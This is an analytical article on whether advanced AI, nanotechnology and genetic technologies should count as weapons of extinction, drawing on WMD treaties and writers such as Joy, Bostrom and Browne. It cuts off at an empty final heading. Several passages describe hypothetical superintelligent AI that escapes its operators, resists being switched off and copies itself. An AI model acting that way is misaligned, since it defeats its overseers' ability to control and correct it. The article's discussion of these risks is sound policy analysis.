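# Whether advanced AI, nanotechnology and genetic technologies should be classed as weapons of human extinction

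## The technologies, the idea of extinction and the meaning of "weapon"

Artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic technologies are largely civilian fields of research that some writers on security regard as possible causes of human extinction. The argument took shape soon after 2000, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others began to list ways new technologies might end the species. It returned to the news in 2026, after several heads of AI companies endorsed slowing down the development of their own products. Some writers also argue that if a technology could kill everyone, governments should treat it as they treat nuclear, chemical and biological arms. Whether that follows depends a good deal on the meanings of "extinction" and "weapon", which people on both sides use loosely.

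### The three technologies

Most current AI rests on machine learning, which *Advances in Science and Technology in the Life Sciences* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, defines roughly as algorithms that improve automatically as they take in data. "Advanced AI" usually means general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which can analyse scientific literature, reason through a research problem and suggest experiments. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* lists these alongside narrower tools such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which helps scientists understand proteins. Writers on extinction often mean superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks and does not yet exist. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives the example of a superintelligent machine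 whose makers tell it to solve a mathematical problem, and which turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. This is an extreme case of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), many AI researchers worry more that a state or a group will use AI to wipe out its enemies.

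Nanotechnology is the manipulation of matter at the level of atoms and molecules, at sizes below 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Nearly all products sold as nanotechnology are nanomaterials, such as the fine mineral particles in some sunscreens, or very small structures on computer chips. The fear of extinction concerns molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products by machines that place molecules one by one, which does not yet exist. Bostrom described a mature form of it in which engineers could build robots the size of bacteria that copy themselves and feed on dirt or other organic matter. Someone who released such robots on purpose could destroy the biosphere. The accidental version, in which the robots escape and eat everything, is called "grey goo". Because the two meanings of "nanotechnology" have so little in common, any claim about its danger has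 to specify which one it concerns.

The genetic technologies are a looser group. Gene editing changes the DNA of a living organism, most often with a tool called CRISPR. Gene synthesis builds DNA from its chemical units, the nucleotides, so a laboratory can make a sequence without first obtaining the organism that carries it. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to nearly all offspring and so spreads through a population. UNIDIR stresses that it could change the genetic make-up of an entire population in highly specific ways. Inheritable changes to humans are edits to eggs, sperm or embryos that the resulting children could pass on to their own children. Most discussion of extinction concerns editing and synthesis, because someone might use them to make a pathogen worse than any in nature. Bostrom's "doomsday virus" would have a very high death rate and a long latency, during which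 carriers would spread it without knowing.

### Extinction and catastrophe

Human extinction is the death of every human being, or of so many that the species cannot recover. A global catastrophe is worldwide harm that leaves survivors able to recover, though it can kill a large share of humanity.

Bostrom similarly sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Car theft is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. He reserved the term "existential risk" for global, terminal risks, which would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. He excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade because humanity could eventually recover from both, though he noted that calling such disasters endurable does not mean they are acceptable.

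His term covers both extinction and futures in which people survive but can never develop further. Journalists use it even more broadly. The Straits Times counts cyberwarfare and mass disinformation among four "existential threats", and one of its examples is an attack that exposed some 400 million Mexican government records. That attack was a serious crime, but it did not threaten the survival of the species.

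The arithmetic shows how far apart catastrophe and extinction lie. About 8.2 billion people are alive today.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would be by far the worst event in history, but it would leave about as many people as live in New York City. One that killed 99.99% would leave roughly the population of San Francisco. Each further nine in the percentage divides the number of survivors by ten, and it takes ten nines in total to get below one person.

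The share of humanity that any single agent kills is the share it reaches multiplied by the share of those reached who die. If a disease infects 99% of all people and kills 99% of the infected, it kills about 98% of humanity and leaves some 163 million people alive. For fewer than 820,000 to remain, both figures must exceed 99.99%. The disease would have to reach almost every remote island, research station and submarine crew, and almost nobody could be resistant to it. A very high death rate among the infected is therefore weak evidence that a disease threatens extinction, unless there is also evidence about how many people it would reach.

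Extinction does not require a direct toll of 100%, however. A few thousand survivors on different continents might never find one another, and a larger group might starve in its second winter. Bostrom made this point about nuclear war, arguing that civilisation could collapse even if some people survived the immediate effects. He did not claim to know whether humans in stone-age conditions would be hardier than other animals. The lower rows of the table are uncertain because how many survivors are enough depends on where they are, what they know and the state of the land. The table does show that "billions dead" and "everyone dead" are different claims.

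### The 1948 definition of a weapon of mass destruction

International practice already has a class for extreme weapons, called weapons of mass destruction (WMD). It goes back to the UN Security Council's Commission for Conventional Armaments, which had to distinguish conventional arms from other kinds. TIME's *ARMAMENTS*, a short report on the Commission's discussions, records that Franklin A. Lindsay, a US adviser, proposed including any instrument or invention that could kill and destroy on the scale of a plague, flood, famine or earthquake. His test was scale, regardless of what the thing was for or whether anyone thought of it as a weapon.

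The Commission settled on different wording in 1948, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) reproduces. It lists "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons" and adds "any weapons developed in the future" whose characteristics are "comparable in destructive effect" to those of the atomic bomb or the other listed weapons.

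The list included a weapon that nobody was known to have. Radioactive material weapons, now called radiological weapons, would injure people by scattering radioactive substances, and the United Nations (1985) still described them as "not known to exist at present". Diplomats had nevertheless been working on a ban since 1969, on Malta's initiative. So the fact that nobody has used nanotechnology to build a molecular weapon does not by itself keep such a weapon out of the class. Governments could name radiological weapons early because they knew fairly exactly what one would be.

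With the open clause, the drafters extended the same foresight to devices nobody had yet imagined, and gave UN members a basis for later votes on new types of WMD. But the clause covers only "weapons developed in the future", which is narrower than Lindsay's "instrument or invention", because a thing must be a weapon before its effects are compared with those of the bomb. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1977) assumed that such weapons would come from military research. Much of today's work on AI and genetics takes place in companies, universities and hospitals, and the drafters did not say how destructive a civilian product would have to be to count as a weapon.

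The definition also sets a minimum level of destruction, which is not very high. A new weapon qualifies if its destructive effect is comparable to that of any listed weapon, and the listed weapons differ in power. In *Weapons of Mass Destruction and World Politics*, a set of teaching notes from MIT, the political scientist Van Evera remarked that people group them together "perhaps unwisely", since nuclear and biological weapons are potentially far more powerful than chemical ones. A shell filled with nerve agent and a virus that killed 8.2 billion people would both be weapons of mass destruction, and the Commission created no separate class for extinction.

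"Weapon of human extinction" is not an established category, and searches for the phrase found no treaty, law or official text that uses it. Similar phrases appear in informal sources. PERMANENT's *Weapons of Mass Extinction (WME)*, a web page from around 2002 by a group that promotes space settlement, applies the phrase to biotechnology and nanotechnology. It mainly warns of an accident in which one careless "lab cowboy" releases something that wipes out humanity, so "weapon" is an odd word for it. The page proposes a space colony as the remedy and does not mention arms control. Its prediction that self-replicating machines were "perhaps" 20 years away has not come true. Warrior Maven's *Do nuclear weapons have pure military significance* suggests that nuclear arms might be useful as weapons of "omnicide", the killing of everything. Neither text has legal force. As a working term, "weapon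 of human extinction" can mean something that could cause human extinction and that someone makes, holds or uses to do harm.

### What "classing" a technology can mean

People who want a technology classed as a weapon may be asking for any of several things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

They may only want to describe a danger. The European Leadership Network, a security policy think tank, writes that the convergence of AI and biotechnology poses "an existential risk" to particular groups and to the population at large. Whether this is true depends on facts about pathogens and software. If it is true, it supports the network's complaint that the office supporting the treaty against biological weapons has far too few resources. The network can make that complaint without calling AI a weapon.

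Placing a technology in a legal category, by contrast, gives officials powers and everyone else duties, through measures such as bans, licences, inspections and prison terms. The text of the treaty or statute determines what the category covers, which can differ greatly from the ordinary meaning of the words. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, the FBI's criminal complaint described a home-made pressure-cooker bomb as a "weapon of mass destruction", which was correct under the relevant US statute. A legal label therefore does not always reflect the size of the danger, and a government could in principle apply one to a technology that has no chance of killing everyone.

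A government or an international body can also make a political declaration that something threatens survival. The declaration may bind nobody, but it can still influence budgets and military deployments. Scholars of international relations use the term securitisation for presenting an issue as a threat to survival in order to justify exceptional measures. Tan (2024), in *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, argues that a state which labels something a threat helps to create the insecurity it then tries to remove. She quotes a remark by Bousquet and colleagues that "no human artefact is intrinsically a weapon", and concludes that discussing a new technology as a military tool already starts to turn it into one. She may push this too far, since a virus with a 90% death rate would be dangerous whatever anyone called it. But the history of the WMD label gives her some support. The United States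 and its allies justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by citing weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. They found only old chemical munitions, which they judged unusable.

These uses can conflict. An honest description should state any doubts ("this might kill everyone, though probably not"). But every such qualification weakens a declaration, and a criminal statute can hardly include them.

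### Four questions, tried on a warhead and a reactor

Four questions separate the things that the phrase "weapon of human extinction" runs together:

1. Could it kill everyone?
2. Does anyone make it or use it to do harm?
3. Does someone direct it?
4. Can an outsider tell it apart from peaceful uses?

The table above shows why the question about harm is needed. The question about purpose reflects both the ordinary meaning of "weapon" and the treaty rule that bans an agent according to the purpose for which someone holds it. The two questions need to be separate because something can be very lethal without being a weapon, as in a case Bostrom reported. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control created a modified mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and about half of the vaccinated ones.

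The question about direction is included because of AI. A weapon is ordinarily aimed by someone whom others can deter, bargain with or punish. A superintelligence that had escaped its operators would have no such person directing it. Calling it a weapon would suggest that an enemy was using it, even though the problem is the lack of anyone in control.

Whether a ban could work depends on the answer to the last question. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company conceded that such research could lead to better vaccines but could also make the pathogen more dangerous. Such research is called dual use because the same knowledge, material or equipment can serve peaceful or harmful ends. An inspector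 who looked only at the experiment could not be sure which end it served. Tan describes a similar difficulty with weapons in space. Most conventional arms have a recognisable warhead and delivery system, but an attack on a satellite might come from a beam or software.

A nuclear warhead clearly meets the test for a weapon. Engineers build it to destroy, a chain of command decides on its use, and an inspector who finds one need not ask whether it has a peaceful purpose. The risk of accident makes human direction a little less clear, since Bostrom pointed out that large arsenals on hair-trigger alert carry a significant risk of accidental war. AI might one day make it less clear still. The research organisation RAND concluded in 2025, the Los Angeles Times reports, that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons because command systems have strict safeguards, but that this could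 change if AI models became part of the decision chain.

Yet a single nuclear warhead can destroy a city but cannot come near to killing 8.2 billion people. Bostrom left open whether even an all-out nuclear war would cause extinction. The climatic effects were poorly known, and future arsenals might grow larger than those of the Cold War. For a risk to exist, he thought it was enough that nobody could be sure humanity would survive. He did not consider a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, an existential risk. The standard example of a terrible weapon is therefore at best a doubtful weapon of extinction, and then only as part of an arsenal of thousands.

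A civilian power reactor uses the same physics as a nuclear weapon but has almost none of the features of a weapon of extinction. Bostrom gave reactors "a zero chance of destroying the whole planet". Utilities build them to make electricity, and although operators direct them, that no more makes them weapons than it does trains. A reactor can be hard to distinguish from part of a weapons programme, however, because it produces plutonium, which brings a state with the necessary skill closer to a bomb. In 1981 Israel judged from outside that an unfinished reactor in Iraq was meant for weapons, and its air force destroyed it. Prime Minister Menachem Begin defended the raid by saying that Israel would not permit an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction.

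The four questions have no sensible answers when applied to "nuclear technology" as a whole, because the term covers warheads, reactors and machines that treat cancer with radiation. The Commission of 1948 avoided this difficulty by listing kinds of weapon rather than fields of science. "AI", "nanotechnology" and "genetic technologies" are similarly broad terms, so anyone who proposes to class them as weapons has to show either that the whole field belongs in the category or which part of it does.

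## The case for classing them as weapons of extinction

Proponents usually start from nuclear arms. Governments guard these weapons, limit by treaty who may own them, and track the uranium and plutonium used to make them, because a single bomb can destroy a city. They argue that a technology that could kill everyone would be far worse. If it also required no uranium, enrichment plant or government backing, many more people could obtain it, and it would be odd to control it less strictly than an artillery shell filled with nerve agent.

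Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Advanced AI, nanotechnology and genetic technologies could each kill every human being.
2. Using them in this way would take less material and fewer people than building nuclear weapons.
3. Security policy already classes things by how much they can destroy.
4. These technologies therefore belong in the gravest class of weapon.

The best-known writers on this side each supply some of the steps. They feared different things, though, and they proposed different remedies.

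### Self-replication and "knowledge-enabled mass destruction"

The first two premises come mainly from Bill Joy, who in 2000 was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines, because their products could copy themselves. He pointed out that one robot can become many, while a bomb explodes only once.

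Some arithmetic shows why this worried him. A single copy needs only 33 doublings to become more than 8.2 billion, one for every person alive. Starting with a thousand copies saves just ten of those doublings, so the size of the initial effort hardly affects the size of the result. By contrast, a state that wants to bomb twice as many cities needs roughly twice as many warheads. Self-replication links the first two premises because it might let a technology reach everyone and would also let a small group set it off. However, the calculation assumes that nothing interrupts the doubling, and real replicators run out of food or meet resistance.

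Joy described a different disaster for each field. Genetics could produce a "White Plague", named after a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a contagious disease. Nanotechnology could produce grey goo. Joy quoted Eric Drexler, who popularised molecular manufacturing and warned that replicators could turn the biosphere to dust within days if nobody prepared for them. On robots, Joy cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected superior machines to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Moravec's robots are hard to describe as a weapon because nobody aims them at anyone.

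Joy then contrasted these fields with the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological programmes tended to be large. He thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, which individuals or small groups could have. He called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", a phrase that covers accidents as well as attacks. He presented it as an addition to weapons of mass destruction, so he was proposing a new category rather than placing the new technologies in the old one.

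Part of Joy's essay also counts against the claim that these weapons would cause extinction. Herbert's plague kills selectively. Joy argued that a person need not be suicidal to release a nanotechnological weapon, because its designers could confine it to one region or to people with certain genes. That would make it more attractive to use and less likely to kill everyone. Joy took his probabilities of extinction from the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk at 30% or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Both figures are personal judgements about the human future as a whole, so they are poor evidence about any one technology. Joy's own forecast that the breakthrough to molecular assemblers would probably come within 20 years has failed.

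### Giving up knowledge, and the first replies

Joy argued for what he called relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing "certain kinds of knowledge". He rejected colonising space because it would leave most people behind, and defensive shields because they might be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. The artificial immune system that Drexler had proposed for the biosphere, for example, could end up attacking it.

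Joy modelled his proposal on the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by the conventions against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993). By his account, the United States realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. He admitted that the model fitted badly. In 1945 the commercial and military uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separable, and tests left radioactivity that outsiders could measure. The uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics cannot be separated in that way. He therefore expected inspections on an unprecedented scale, in computer networks as well as in buildings, and asked scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it. He did not address the fact that the 1972 convention lets states give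 up a weapon and keep microbiology, whereas he wanted to give up some of the science.

Several early critics attacked this remedy without disputing the danger. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, defended Joy against people who thought his scenarios impossible, and expected that a routine laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he read Joy as wanting to abandon whole fields, such as nanotechnology. He argued that this would deny treatments to cancer patients and drive the work underground, leaving terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would agree not to build machines that could replicate in the natural environment, and any replicator would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server. He conceded that no such safeguard exists in biology.

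*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) objected to relinquishment on the grounds that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology, which is fairly easy to detect, and so could hardly expect to stop every company and hidden group from working in these fields. MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) rejected relinquishment because human reasoning cannot anticipate what a technology will do. But if people cannot foresee the effects of research, they also cannot be confident that it is safe.

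Kurzweil also offered computer viruses as a test case. They replicate and do damage, but the damage had come to less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit of computers and networks, because defences had improved along with the attacks. He acknowledged that computer viruses rarely kill anyone and argued that a deadlier threat would produce a stronger response. A stronger response is plausible for a danger that grows in stages, but it would be little help against one that could kill everybody the first time, because defenders would have no earlier attack to learn from.

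Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, disputed the danger. They recalled that futurists of the 1950s had expected a small nuclear plant in every home, overlooking the protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours who later greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. They thought Joy had made the same mistake by treating the step from genetic engineering to a White Plague, or from computer simulations to runaway nanotechnology, as trivial, much as futurologists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million".

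Their view has held up well on nanotechnology but not on AI. They thought computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, which is hard to defend given how well current chatbots use language. Their examples of social control also have limited reach. Consumer boycotts and protests had hurt the companies that sold genetically modified crops, but they can't put the same pressure on a terrorist making a pathogen, who has no customers.

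### Altered humans and the risk of genocide

The American legal scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi used the term "weapon" in a different sense. In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), they called species-altering experiments "potential weapons of mass destruction", by which they meant cloning a person or making inheritable genetic changes, not releasing a pathogen.

They reasoned that cloning would lead to attempts to produce "better" children. If those attempts succeeded, a new human species or subspecies would emerge, which they called the "posthuman". Posthumans would probably regard ordinary people as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter. Ordinary people, fearing this, might kill the posthumans first. They argued that this "predictable potential for genocide" made the experiments potential weapons and the unaccountable genetic engineer a potential bioterrorist.

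Unlike a plague, which kills the people it infects, a modified child harms nobody. The deaths in this scenario result from what other people decide to do, perhaps generations later. If that is enough to make something a weapon, so is anything likely to split people into hostile camps, including a new religion. "Predictable" is also too strong a word for this outcome. For the scenario to end in extinction, parents must move on from cloning to enhancement, the enhancement must work, a separate species must form, relations must collapse into mass killing, and the posthumans must win so completely that no ordinary human survives. Even if each of these five steps had an even chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3%. If ordinary humans struck first and won, the result would be genocide but not human extinction.

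Annas and colleagues did not need this claim to justify their policy. They drafted a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, which would require states to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned or deliberately modified embryo. The draft warns of genocide and slavery but does not mention weapons, and they thought the physical and psychological dangers of the experiments were reason enough for a treaty. Their comparison with weapons has nonetheless lasted. *Creating superhumans, disrupting human nature* (Kornienko, 2025) cites them as an example of writers who think genetic enhancement endangers the species.

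Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, quoted the passage about weapons and rejected it, though he was not a neutral judge because he was defending wide access to enhancement. He argued that bioweapons and medical genetics are separate issues, and that a reasonable person can want strict control of bioweapons while promoting medical genetics, including inheritable changes. He also thought a continuum of people with different modifications was much more likely than a split into two species. Modern societies already contain people of very unequal strength and intelligence, and laws stop the strong from killing the weak. He noted that the tallest 90% of the population could in principle gang up on the shortest 10%, but do not.

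The first of these points is the strongest objection to the label, because a government could ban every bioweapon without restricting fertility clinics. His trust in laws is less convincing, because laws have failed to prevent many genocides. But those genocides took place between groups of the same species, which suggests that controlling gene editing would do little about the causes of mass killing.

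Bostrom made an exception for a being so capable that it could take over the planet alone, because laws might not restrain it. He thought superintelligent machines might raise this concern within a few decades. He wanted to require anyone about to launch one to make a strong case that doing so was safer than the alternative.

### A weapon that controls itself

By 2026 that exception had become the main subject of the debate. Des Browne, a former UK Defence Secretary who had worked for years on nuclear disarmament, called for a ban on superintelligent AI in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He wrote that a nuclear weapon is an instrument that cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off, while a superintelligent AI could do all three. He argued that people who built one would hand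 control of the most powerful weapon ever seen "to the weapon itself".

Calling superintelligence a weapon is close to a contradiction. A weapon is an instrument that someone uses, and Browne fears superintelligence because nobody would control it. He also calls such systems "threat actors", which fits his description better. A machine that nobody commands has no owner to deter, so the safe course is to ban building it. Browne calls for such a ban, first in Britain and then through a coalition of states. The prohibition he signed in 2025 would last until scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public consents.

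Browne relies on warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of AI companies for the claim that superintelligence could cause extinction. He compares their position with that of the physicists who feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists calculated the risk, found it extremely small and went ahead. (Joy, who tells the same story, puts the risk at three in a million.) Browne argues that AI scientists cannot offer similar reassurance because they know of no way to control a system more intelligent than people. He is right that no reassuring calculation exists for AI. But not knowing how to control a system does not show how likely it is to kill everyone, and he describes no mechanism by which it would.

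In November 2022 the State Department commissioned a study from Gladstone AI, a four-person company, as part of a contract worth $250,000, TIME reported. The company interviewed more than 200 people and released its report in March 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), states that advanced AI is creating "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling" catastrophic risks, and it includes human extinction among the possible catastrophes. A disclaimer states that these are not the views of the US government, so the report is not evidence that the government has classed AI as a weapon.

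The executive summary doesn't define "WMD-enabling" or "WMD-like". "WMD-enabling" presumably means that AI helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Nover's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* describes the same approach at that office, which was concerned that hostile states or terrorists might use AI to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The weapon is then the bomb or the pathogen, which the 1948 definition already covers, and the AI is more like the centrifuge that enriches the uranium. "WMD-like" seems to refer to AI that does comparable damage itself, either because someone has stolen it and turned it against the United States or because its developers have lost control of it. The term compares the scale of the harm but leaves open whether the AI is a weapon.

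The remedies Harris and colleagues proposed are also hard to reconcile with Joy's second premise. They wanted a licensing agency, criminal and civil liability, an international AI agency and controls on the AI supply chain. They measured security by the "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch to match the best existing one, and gave the example of a regime that would keep others 18 months from matching GPT-4. If knowledge alone were enough to build advanced AI, controls on chips could not delay anyone by 18 months. The premise fits AI better after training, when a thief, or anyone who downloads an openly published model, can run a system that only a large company could have built.

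### Whether capacity alone makes a weapon

The authors differ in which premises they argue for and which they take as given.

| Source | Could kill everyone | Needs little material and few people | Destructive capacity decides the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Argued, mainly from self-replication | Argued | Not used; he coins a separate term |
| Annas and colleagues | Argued only as far as genocide | Not argued | Assumed |
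| RUSI (Browne) | Taken from scientists' warnings | Not claimed; large companies are the builders | Assumed |
| Harris and colleagues | Named as the worst case | Argued for copying models, less for building them | Suggested by "WMD-like" |

The conclusion depends on the third premise, which nobody in the table defends. The premise is also inaccurate about existing policy, because the 1948 definition covers only weapons, not everything that is equally destructive.

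The capacity to kill everyone doesn't make something a weapon. A large enough asteroid could kill everyone, but nobody treats asteroids as a problem for arms control. Capacity still matters for policy, since an accidental plague can kill as many people as a deliberate one, and that is a good reason to spend as much on preventing accidents as on preventing attacks.

The second premise can repair some of this, because it raises the chance that somebody would use the technology to do harm. Suppose a million people could build a device that would end humanity, and in any year one in ten million of them would be willing to try. The chance of an attempt would then be about 10% a year. If only a hundred people could build it, and the same proportion were willing, the annual chance would fall to one in 100,000. The numbers are invented, but they show why a technology can become much more dangerous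 as more people become able to use it, even if its destructive power stays the same. This is the most persuasive version of the case, and it explains why Joy emphasizes individuals rather than states.

*The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* (2017) criticizes an argument that bioethicists have applied to one technology after another: evil people exist, and the new technology makes a pathogen easier and cheaper to produce and the work easier to hide, so bioterrorism is likely. But producing a pathogen can become easier and still be very hard. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax in the only verified bioterrorist attacks meant to cause mass casualties. The attacks failed so completely that police learned of them only after the cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo metro two years later.

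The paper adds that a catastrophe, which it defines as the death of at least 10% of humanity, is a very high bar. An attack that killed a million people would be by far the worst in the history of terrorism, but a catastrophe would require about 800 times as many deaths. Governments would respond to such an attack with surveillance and regulation severe enough to make a second one much harder. Terrorists would therefore have to acquire the power to cause a catastrophe before anyone had carried out a smaller successful attack, which the paper considers possible but not very likely.

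This depends on whether attacks would grow in stages. Anthrax attacks probably would, because anthrax rarely spreads between people and an attacker has to release more of it to kill more. With a contagious pathogen, the first successful attack could cause a worldwide epidemic. Joy warned more generally that the breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication could come suddenly. History cannot settle the question, because no terrorist group is known to have released an engineered contagious disease.

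Even if Joy is right about this, the argument applies to particular products. It gives governments a reason to treat a pathogen designed to spread and kill as the most serious kind of weapon, but not the gene synthesis machine that is also used to make vaccines. The proposals from Joy and others are similarly narrow. Joy wanted to give up certain kinds of knowledge, Annas and colleagues would ban certain pregnancies, and Browne would prohibit superintelligence while leaving other AI legal.

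## The case against classing whole technologies as weapons

People who believe an engineered plague might kill billions can still object to classing genetic technology as a weapon. One reason is that the treaties against biological and chemical weapons ban materials according to their intended use, so the same bacteria can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in an arms programme. Another is that some of the worst disasters would have no attacker. A virus could leak from a laboratory, or an AI system could escape its operators, and kill people.

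### How the treaties define a weapon

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which 189 states have joined, was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). In its first article, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The article bans agents according to their purpose instead of listing germs, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion.

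Suppose a laboratory keeps twenty vials of anthrax bacteria to test vaccines on animals. The Biological Weapons Convention allows this, because both the type of agent and the amount suit the work. If an army acquires twenty identical vials so that it can later fill spray tanks, it breaks the convention even if the vials never leave the freezer. No test on the bacteria could distinguish the two stocks. An investigator would have to find out who pays for the laboratory, what its staff write in their notebooks and whether there are spray tanks in the next building. The amount may also reveal the purpose, since testing a vaccine doesn't require a tonne of anthrax.

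The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 works in a similar way. The text published by its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their ingredients "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone; and law enforcement. According to *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, this wording makes prohibition the default, so a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose.

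Chlorine is the usual example. Industry produces and uses more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, far too much for inspectors to follow, and the convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, leave it out. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* nevertheless describes it as a chemical recently used as a weapon. Chlorine is an industrial product when an engineer treats drinking water with it and a chemical weapon when a soldier releases it to kill people. The schedules help officials decide what to inspect, and the annex that contains them states that they are not a definition of chemical weapons.

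A purpose rule differs most from a list when an agent is new. The attackers who poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 used a Novichok nerve agent that was not yet on the schedules. The purpose rule still covered it because they meant it to kill. Member states added Novichoks to the schedules only in 2019. According to The Trench, Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the purpose rule, a reading that would leave newly invented poisons uncovered.

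Whether hardware counts as a chemical weapon also depends on its purpose. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, an explanation by India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, says the treaty defines chemical weapons by their makers' intent. A shell is a chemical weapon if it was designed specifically to spread a toxic chemical. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* adds that this is true even if an army stores the shell and the chemical separately.

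Neither treaty classes a whole science as a weapon. A critic of the label can therefore agree with Joy that an engineered virus might be worse than a nuclear bomb, but reply that a state that keeps such a virus to use in an attack is already breaking the law.

### A gene synthesiser and a general AI model

The Biological Weapons Convention does not treat a gene synthesiser as a weapon, because the machine is neither a biological agent nor designed to deliver one. The convention allows a vaccine company to make viral DNA with it, since the purpose is peaceful. A government that uses the same machine to build a virus for an attack violates the convention by developing the virus, but the machine is still laboratory equipment.

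The chemical convention goes further on equipment, with a separate category, the "chemical weapons production facility". This covers equipment and buildings designed, built or used since 1946 to make the most dangerous chemicals, or others that have no peaceful use above one tonne a year. An ordinary chemical plant can fall into this category because of its past use, though the definition exempts plants that can make less than a tonne. Negotiators could write a similar clause for gene synthesisers, but an exemption by weight would make no sense for organisms that copy themselves.

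Quantity is a less reliable sign of a weapons programme in biology than in chemistry. A tonne of nerve agent in a warehouse is strong evidence of such a programme, but twenty vials of a contagious virus could be enough for a vaccine trial or to start a worldwide epidemic, so an inspector can learn almost nothing from the amount. This is a serious weakness because the agents that might threaten extinction are the contagious ones.

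AI models fall outside both treaties because software is neither a chemical nor an organism, but the purpose rule can be applied to them by analogy. A cylinder of chlorine has one holder at a time, and a court can try to establish what that person intended to do with it. A general AI model has a developer who sells it for lawful work and perhaps millions of simultaneous users, most of whom want help with everyday tasks such as writing an email. If their purposes decided its status, the same model would be a weapon in some conversations and not in others. Quantity doesn't help to classify it either, because a copy used for cancer research is identical to one used to design a toxin.

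The rule makes more sense if it applies to what a particular user does, or to a version built for harm, such as a model that an army trains to design nerve agents. Even then, a system's purpose can change quickly. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) cites earlier research in which scientists readily repurposed drug-discovery AI systems to generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of them missing from official watchlists.

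Classing AI as a whole as a weapon would also take a tool away from the people who enforce the existing bans. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025) describe how AI could help detect breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention, for instance by distinguishing engineered organisms from natural ones or screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also warn that violators could use AI to design and hide biological agents. Both uses require much the same skills and software, so banning the field to prevent one would prevent the other too.

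The dual-use argument shows that a government can regulate a field without classing it as a weapon, and that banning the whole field would sacrifice far more benefits than banning the harmful purpose. People sometimes also use it to argue that governments should leave a technology alone because it has peaceful uses. That does not follow, since enriched uranium fuels power stations and inspectors still count it.

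### Defining weaponisation by intent and capability

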